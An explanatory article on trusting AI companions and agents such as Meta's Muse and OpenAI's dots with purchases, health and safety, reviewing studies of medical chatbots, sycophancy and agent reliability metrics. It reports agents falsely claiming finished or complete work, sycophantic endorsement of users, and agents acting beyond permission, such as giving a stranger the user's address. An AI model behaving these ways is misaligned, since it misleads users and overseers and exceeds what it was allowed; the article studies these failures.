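# Trusting AI companions with money, health and safety: the reliability and accountability that delegation requires

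## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI companion?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses over time, that remembers them, and that they may treat as a confidant or helper. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through their accounts, devices or payment methods. These used to be separate products, but in the autumn of 2026 Meta and OpenAI each released a consumer product that combines them. A person can now message a system that remembers what their friends can't eat and can also buy the groceries.

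People delegate a decision to an AI companion when they let its judgment determine what happens, either by acting on its advice or by letting it act for them. They do this with purchases, email and symptoms, and sometimes in a crisis. How much they delegate varies widely, which is easiest to see by keeping one request the same and changing only the terms of the delegation.

### One trip, five degrees of delegation

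Suppose someone wants a week in Lisbon for two and has $5,000 to spend.

Someone planning a trip might ask an AI companion only for information, such as which airlines fly to a city and what hotels there cost. The AI returns a list, and the person compares the options, chooses and pays. A wrong price does little harm because the person will see the right one at checkout.

A recommendation goes further. If the AI recommends the Tuesday flight and a particular hotel, and the person books both without looking at anything else, the AI has chosen the trip, even though the person entered the card details. This is already delegation, although no software has accessed an account, and people easily overlook it because it feels like taking advice. Much of what people delegate to AI in medical matters takes this form, as when someone stays home instead of going to a hospital because of a chatbot's answer.

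With approved action, the agent makes the booking itself but asks the traveller for approval first. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* recounts OpenAI's favourite early story about its own agents, in which one spotted an invoice that a tester had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Approval gives the user real control, but less than it appears to. By the time the traveller sees "Hotel X, seven nights, $1,940", the agent has already discarded every other hotel in Lisbon without showing them to the traveller.

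Standing authority is permission to act repeatedly within set limits without asking each time. Suppose the traveller now tells the agent to book anything suitable, keep the total under $5,000, and rebook if fares fall. The $5,000 was previously a preference, but it is now a limit on what the agent may do, and a poorly defined one. The traveller hasn't said whether baggage fees count towards it, whether a nonrefundable fare is acceptable at $4,900, or whether the agent may cancel one booking to make a better one, so the agent has to decide.

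People can also grant standing authority without quite noticing. OpenAI's agents can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user checks the address and approves the login once, and the agent then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The agent still needs separate approval for a purchase, but a user who approved the login to let it check a booking may not have meant to give it access the following week.

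Finally, the agent may act on its own initiative. For example, it may find an empty week in the user's calendar and a cheap fare when nobody has asked for a trip. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a smaller case. The agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

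The television case complicates the ladder because whoever starts a task may not be the one who makes the final decision. The agent chose the task but waited for permission, so the user kept more control than a traveller who asked for Lisbon and let the agent decide the rest. Delegation is most complete when the agent both chooses the task and finishes it without asking.

### How companions and agents became one product

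Companion apps and general chatbots have converged. Companion apps such as Replika, which dates from 2017, offered memory and a steady personality but didn't handle users' money. General chatbots then gained memory too. In 2024, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT memory that carried over between conversations. Chatbots later gained the ability to act for users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a ChatGPT that used its own computer to carry out requests, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four.

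An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), uses email to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot helps draft an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

That story covers Muse, a Meta product that launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, much as they would message a friend, and it can act on details they mentioned only once. Each Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, and a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything it sends to the internet. Muse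 asks the user before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do. Users set its access to each service separately, so they can let it read their mail without letting it send any.

What Muse can do also depends on other companies. Two weeks after the launch, PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) reported that PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster gave it access and Amazon had blocked it.

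OpenAI announced its own agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to TechSpot, each dot has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot does research that nobody requested, it uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages or change anything in a connected app. Purchases need approval, and users must change their passwords themselves. Within those limits, a dot's tasks range from scheduling meetings to making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the agents as taking on "ongoing responsibility". Users give a dot goals and define what it may do by itself. In November, OpenAI added a wallet that lets its agents buy things, according to *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information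 to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026).

At first, dots came mainly with OpenAI's more expensive plans. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers, including those in Europe, where Muse is not yet available. A third product, Anthropic's Claude Duet, has been in research preview since 21 October (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). All three companies entered the market within about six weeks.

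ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, is a separate space inside ChatGPT where people can connect medical records and wellness apps, then ask about a test result or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care and was not for diagnosis or treatment, so on the ladder, OpenAI is offering information. But a user can decide to skip the doctor after reading its explanation of a blood test, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has to approve that decision.

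### How many people delegate, and how much

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Fewer use it regularly. According to internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after the launch just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and just over 4 million used it in any way.

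The number of accounts is a poor measure of delegation, since someone who asks Muse for a dinner menu and someone who lets it buy the dinner count the same. Spending is a better measure. Zuckerberg said that among engaged users who had bought things through Muse, more than a quarter spent over $200 on an average purchase, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, an article on a Ukrainian technology site. He also said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, and that many connected their email or calendars. Demand was high enough that he had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

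The figures for health are larger but are weaker evidence of delegation. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, it said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness. That count covers all of ChatGPT and includes people who were merely curious. Only those who did what the answer recommended delegated anything.

The Muse figures show that people are willing to rely on Muse. Zuckerberg read them as a sign that people trust its security, but they don't show whether this reliance amounts to trust or whether the trust is deserved. Philosophers have worked for decades on the difference between reliance and trust.

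### Relying on a tool and trusting someone

Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point. It observes that people can rely on one another without trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you and counting on them, out of good will, not to. She also described trust as letting someone take care of a thing you value, with some discretion over how.

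Baier's account fits delegation well because it includes discretion. She imagined a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The babysitter means well and the child is safe, but the babysitter has failed the parents by misjudging how much they had handed over. An agent makes the same mistake if it cancels a traveller's existing booking to get a superb $4,900 hotel package. OpenAI faced a similar problem with a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back the day before it announced dots. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Users want an agent to be persistent, but only within the job they gave it.

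Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that an AI is not the kind of thing one can trust, and that what people call trust in AI is reliance. On his view, trust requires a party that has feelings towards the truster or that others can hold responsible, and an AI meets neither requirement. He also thought that calling this reliance "trust" does harm, because it draws attention away from the people who build and deploy the system, who ought to answer for it.

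C. Thi Nguyen took the other side in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), arguing that to trust something is to rely on it and stop asking whether it will fail. Climbers trust their ropes this way, and most people trust their phones. They can even feel betrayed when a rope or phone fails, because they had built it into the way they think and act.

Nguyen seems right about the psychology. Users grant standing authority in order to stop checking, and products that remember them and chat like friends make it easier to stop. But a rope has no obligations to the climber. If it snaps, the climber or the climber's family will hold responsible whoever made it, sold it or tied it on, which is Ryan's point. Nguyen and Ryan can both be right about delegation: the user takes up an unquestioning attitude towards the agent, while any duty to deserve that attitude falls on the people and companies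 behind it. Those companies' motives therefore matter. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete. Human travel agents have long earned commissions too, so the arrangement is not damning, but it gives the traveller a reason to ask whose interests shaped Muse's choice of hotel.

### Two conditions

If the agent is something to rely on and the people behind it are the ones to trust, then a person who hands it a decision needs evidence that it is reliable and someone who will answer for its errors.

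Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. In the Lisbon case, a consistent agent books an equally sensible trip if the traveller repeats the request tomorrow. A robust one copes when the traveller words the request differently or the airline redesigns its website. If the agent is predictable, the traveller can tell beforehand which bookings it is likely to get wrong. Its failures could be as minor as booking a middle seat or as serious as booking a nonrefundable week in the wrong month.

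Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an error, correct it and compensate for the loss. If the agent books the wrong month, for example, that party has to find out why, get the travellers onto the right flight and pay the difference. Muse's record of its actions would help explain the error. Meta also advertises that eligible items bought through Link, Stripe's payment service, are protected against damage, loss and price drops and come with a return guarantee. This is useful to shoppers, but it mostly covers problems with the goods rather than mistakes by the agent.

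Neither reliability nor accountability makes up for a lack of the other. Even if a company promised to pay for every mistake, users would still have reason to care how many there were, partly because money does not undo everything. TechSpot reports that Muse told a stranger on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived, without the user's permission, and invited the stranger over. A refund would not make the stranger forget the address, and compensation does not reverse the damage from a stroke that went untreated for a day. People can also claim only for errors they notice. A traveller who paid $300 too much for a hotel because the agent never showed the cheaper one probably won't know there is anything to claim.

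Even a very reliable agent needs someone accountable for its errors. If an agent got one task in a thousand wrong, and the 3 million people who prompted Muse each week gave it one task each, about 3,000 of them would meet an error every week. The low average error rate would not help them. Evidence of reliability also goes out of date, because it describes a particular model working with particular websites, and companies replace their models several times a year. Someone has to be responsible for noticing when the old results no longer hold, and a company that must pay for the errors has more reason to check than one that can leave customers to deal with them.

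## Why does a good conversation say so little about dependable action?

People have usually talked with an AI companion, sometimes for months, before they trust it with anything important. They know that it copes with half-finished sentences and remembers their sister's name. These conversations test only part of what an agent has to do, though many people will treat them as a trial period.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller writes, "Book us something nice for the first week of May, under $5,000." A dependable agent first has to find out what the traveller left out, such as that one of the two people travelling uses a wheelchair. It has to interpret the instruction correctly, since "the first week of May" could start on the 1st or on the first Monday. It has to carry out every step, including dull ones like adding baggage. It has to check the result, because if the payment page freezes, the booking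 may or may not have gone through. Then it has to report truthfully what it did.

An agent can fail at any of these and still send the same cheerful message that everything is booked. Even an agent that got each of the five right 95% of the time would get all five right only about 77% of the time, if the failures were unrelated.

### When people asked chatbots about symptoms

Some of the best evidence on missing facts comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through medical scenarios as though they had the symptoms at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed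 the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

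| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | better than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models' own advice was weaker than their diagnoses. Even someone who described everything perfectly and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

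In conversation with a person, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. The researchers closely read the transcripts of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model.

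More information was lost between the models' suggestions and people's final answers. The correct condition came up in most of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so they had barely managed to tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

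Some failures came from misreading the message. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In the worst example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Each reply could have seemed sensible to its reader, who couldn't see the other reply.

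The usual tests would not have predicted these results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real people did. Their scores on particular scenarios did little or nothing to predict how real people would do.

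### Do newer models ask for what is missing?

Those scores come from data collected between August and October 2024, and today's models would very likely do better on the scenarios when tested without human users. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. A registered trial listed by Syfrah (NCT07250516) makes a similar comparison between laypeople using DeepSeek and laypeople using a search engine. For now, most of the evidence on newer models is less direct.

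Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, studied the opening of the conversation, where many of Bean's participants had left out information. In July 2026 they sent three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the kind of message a sick person might type. One message read "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient in that scenario had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal, but would mention this only later or if asked.

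Across four scenarios and three models, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three replies to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or regular medication, and one suggested toast, rice, bananas and applesauce. The models did much better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three responded to "Chest hurt" by listing emergency warning signs and asking questions.

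The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. Early home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 replies to none. This suggests much of the problem comes from how companies set up the models, which they could change with little effort. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Because the study used four scenarios and ran each combination once, it can show that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

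Newer models can also be inconsistent. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study in which researchers entered each case several times. In 42% of the cases, GPT-5 sometimes gave the right recommendation and sometimes the wrong one, so a person who asks once can't tell which they got.

AI systems designed to ask questions have had better results. In a randomised study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), from Google Research, people rated an AI that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered structured AI help to 5,960 American adults with an upcoming doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged its conversations more comprehensive than those of a basic chatbot and about as safe, and its users were more likely to feel prepared.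 Both studies are encouraging about conversations, but neither shows that more people made the right medical decision, which is what Bean's study measured.

Expertise seems to help as well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. Unlike most people who ask a companion about a rash, medical students have some idea which details matter and which suggestions are silly.

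### When the agent says "done"

An agent that has understood a request still has to carry it out. Coding agents are well suited to studying this because they leave a record of every file they open and every command they run, and researchers can compare that record with the agent's final report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and describe how they had scoped the review. One task was to decide whether a payments service was ready to launch. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The coverage test was lenient and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line from it.

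In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. This need not mislead anyone if the agent discloses it, but in 80.4% of those runs the agent either falsely claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59% to 96% across models and was no lower for more capable ones.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but their reports were safer to rely on than the false ones because anyone reading them would have known to look again.

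These rates don't carry over to everyday tasks. The researchers deliberately made the reviews demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. OpenAI has also since moved from the GPT-5.6 models they tested to GPT-6.

False reports also turn up in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, overstated success was by far the most common problem.

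In one of those cases, a developer asked an agent to fix a database that was missing tables. The agent changed the code and, without checking whether the change worked, said it ensured the tables would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the developer complained, and found that its code was discarding every database command it was supposed to run.

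Agents can also make the opposite mistake. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents on simulated physical tasks and found that some reported success when they had made no progress, while others reached the goal and carried on. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. If an agent is buying something and doesn't notice that it has finished, it could place a second order.

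Smyth and colleagues suggest that an agent may say it has finished when it hasn't because training may reward work that looks complete. If the person or program grading an answer has only the final report, a confident false report can score higher than one that admits a gap. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3.

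### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Companies also train models to be pleasant, which matters especially for companions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

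The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence saying the user was sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with the question. In the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, most models correctly reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warmer one starts by calling coughing "an interesting response".

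To test whether any extra training of this kind would have damaged the models, the researchers trained some of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the original models or better. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, covered two models in this test, and the published version added GPT-4o, with a similar result. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem.

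The five models are now old, and large companies use more elaborate training that could reward warmth and accuracy together. Instructing a model to be warm also had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be. The evidence supports about as much as the published title claims, that warmth "can" reduce accuracy. Still, the researchers believe that many companion apps will keep using simple training methods like theirs, and people are more likely to tell a companion than a search engine that they are sad.

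### Agreement and its effect on decisions

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is easy to miss when the question has no answer to look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models by asking them for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

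The Decoder describes an exchange about someone who left their trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply was that visitors were meant to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether such answers change what people intend to do. In one experiment, 800 people each had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI about a conflict from their own lives. Those in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. The researchers measured only intentions, so the effect on actual relationships is unknown.

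In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people felt more in the right when the reply took their side. Whether the reply had a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one made no significant difference to how right they felt. Making a companion sound more businesslike would therefore not fix the problem, because a businesslike reply can still tell users what they hoped to hear.

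### Why people over-trust

People preferred the sycophantic AI in these experiments, even though it made their judgment worse. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its competence 6% to 8% more, and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

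Confidence has a similar effect. Smyth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showing that an assertive answer can look more factual to human raters without being so. One of Bean's participants explained a medical choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Relying on confidence is a reasonable rule of thumb with people, since someone who explains a tax form fluently has probably filled one in before, but a language model can write just as fluently about a file it never opened. Its confidence would be useful if it matched how often the model was right, but users can't tell from the tone whether it does.

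Memory and apologies probably encourage over-trust too, though the evidence is thinner. A companion that asks how a user's knee is doing has stored a fact about the knee, but it may still book a hotel with four flights of stairs. A friend who remembered the knee would probably think about the stairs, so the user may expect the companion to do the same.

When a person apologizes, it usually suggests that they will be more careful next time. The agents in Yang and colleagues' challenged cases all admitted their mistakes, yet fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. Developers could see that the code was still broken, and 31% of their messages after the first complaint still expressed dissatisfaction. But someone whose AI companion apologizes graciously about a hotel booking may not check whether the booking has changed.

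### What good conversation is worth

Conversational skill still matters, because most requests are vague and an agent needs that skill to draw out the missing facts. If it can't work out what "something nice" means to a particular couple, it will book the wrong hotel however carefully it checks the dates. A bad conversation is therefore good evidence against an agent, but an agent that converses well can still fail in other ways.

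Current agents also do a lot of real work well. They plan and carry out long software projects across many files and sessions, and developers use the results. Even in Smyth's deliberately hard reviews, agents that had read all the lines needed to spot a planted defect reported it 83.2% of the time. Many misses came from material the agents had skipped, so getting them to read all of it would help a lot.

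These agents are usable in software because someone can check the result. The developer with the missing tables didn't have to judge whether the agent sounded sincere, because restarting the server showed whether its report was true. Checking can also be partly automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its actions, and it scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy when separating faithful reports from unfaithful ones.

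The Lisbon traveller can do something similar by checking the airline's own confirmation, instead of the agent's message, to see whether the flight exists and has the right dates. Medical advice is harder to check. Someone who stays home with chest pain because a companion said it was probably a pulled muscle may not find out that the companion was wrong until treatment is much less likely to help.

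## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured, and how do current agents score?

When users can't easily check an agent's work, they need to know beforehand how likely it is to be right. They will usually find an average success rate, such as 80% of the tasks in some test.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of the jobs the Lisbon traveller might give them. One always books flights and hotels correctly and always fails at seat changes and travel insurance. The other completes any given job four times out of five, with no pattern to its failures. The traveller can work around the first agent's weaknesses by handling seats and insurance personally, but can't predict which jobs the second will get wrong. The second agent will complete five jobs in a row only about a third of the time. The 80% average doesn't show this difference between the agents, or how bad their failures are.

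### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers can tell these two agents apart by giving each the same task several times. One common score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. Someone buying a plane ticket needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is

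$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the number of ways to pick k successful attempts, divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Its pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of those attempts include a success, but its pass^8 is only 2.2%. Ten attempts give a rough estimate, and an agent whose true success rate was exactly 80% would manage eight in a row about 17% of the time. Even that is far below what "80%" suggests to most people.

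In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It completed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a leaderboard based on a single run could have shown twice as many successes as the agent could repeat. When different models attempted the same 50 tasks, 18% to 46% of the tasks gave different results between runs, depending on the model.

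### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure more than repeatability. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

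Outcome consistency is the most important of the four consistency metrics for a user. The formula is

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of runs in which the first task succeeded, $p_2$ is the share for the second, and so on. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

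Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each. It books a flight in all five runs, books a hotel in four, and changes a date in two. Its average success rate is 11 out of 15, or 73%. It completes all three tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. For outcome consistency, the tasks score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.47.

If the date change had failed in all five runs, the average success rate would fall to 60%, but consistency would rise to 0.79. An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1. This is reasonable because people can plan around predictable failures, but the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

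According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, four readers noticed a mistake in an earlier version of the formula. That version gave 0 to any task whose runs disagreed at all, so the example above would have scored 0.33. Consistency figures from the original preprint are therefore too low.

The other three consistency metrics measure whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

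Robustness has three metrics, which cover technical faults, changes in the environment (such as a new date format) and reworded instructions. Each is the agent's success rate under those conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" would score poorly on the third metric.

For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. They then group the answers into bands of similar confidence and calculate the calibration error:

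$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

Here N is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in band b, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of those that were right, and $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence. The calibration score is one minus this error. If an agent is 90% confident about each of ten bookings and gets six right, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.7.

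Discrimination compares every success with every failure:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the success had the higher confidence}}{\text{number of successes} \times \text{number of failures}}$$

In the discrimination score, ties in confidence count as half, and 0.5 is no better than chance, according to Princeton's *Methodology*. An agent that is 70% confident about everything and right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but a discrimination score of only 0.5. Its user knows that about three bookings in ten will be wrong but not which three to check. The last predictability metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

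Safety has a narrow meaning here: whether the agent breaks rules while doing its job, such as changing a booking without permission, and how much harm this does. One metric is the share of tasks with no violations. The other reflects the average severity of the violations that do occur, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Together they give

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

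An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. Even the safety score partly hides them, since an agent that did something disastrous on one task in a hundred would still score 0.99. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers of financial agents set a minimum for each measure before the test begins, instead of combining the scores, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

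### How fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The Princeton team used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps of research, often with web browsing or files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in its airline tasks the agent changes bookings and issues refunds while talking to a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

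Each model tried each task five times. The researchers had GPT-4o reword the instructions the way people really type, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they introduced faults such as timeouts, or changed details such as field names. GPT-4o also judged whether an agent had broken any rules.

Princeton publishes a results page for each model. Three of them, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give these scores for the 26 airline tasks:

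| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| No rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Safety score | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four times in five but was almost as consistent as GPT-5.5, because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. The difference between consistency scores of 0.80 and 0.83 means little, because there were only 26 tasks and the score can change by about 0.03 if the results on one task go from consistent to inconsistent. The improvements in calibration and rule-following since Claude 3 Haiku are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

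GPT-5.5 broke a rule about 6% of the time, despite its high safety score of 0.96. The average severity of its violations was 0.6, slightly worse than "medium". Across the models, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

The pattern is much the same across all 15 models. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and newer models broke fewer rules, but consistency barely improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

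Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On the tracker's combined leaderboard, the agent with the highest success rate, 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. For most models on the airline tasks, accepting only the most confident answers would hardly have raised the success rate, so letting an agent act when it is confident and making it ask when it isn't would have been a weak safeguard.

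The models handled technical faults well but were less reliable under ordinary variation in how people write. In Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, one agent's success rate did not fall at all with faults but fell by 30% with rewording. Rewording did less damage on the airline tasks, where an agent has only a few possible actions, than on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead it to run a completely different web search.

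### How much depends on the test?

The researchers list several limits. They used only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and passes it the results, and a different one could produce quite different scores. Their judge, GPT-4o, is an AI model that can be unreliable and is older than most of the models it judged. Where they could, they set the models' randomness to zero, so products with a higher setting may be less consistent than the models were in these tests.

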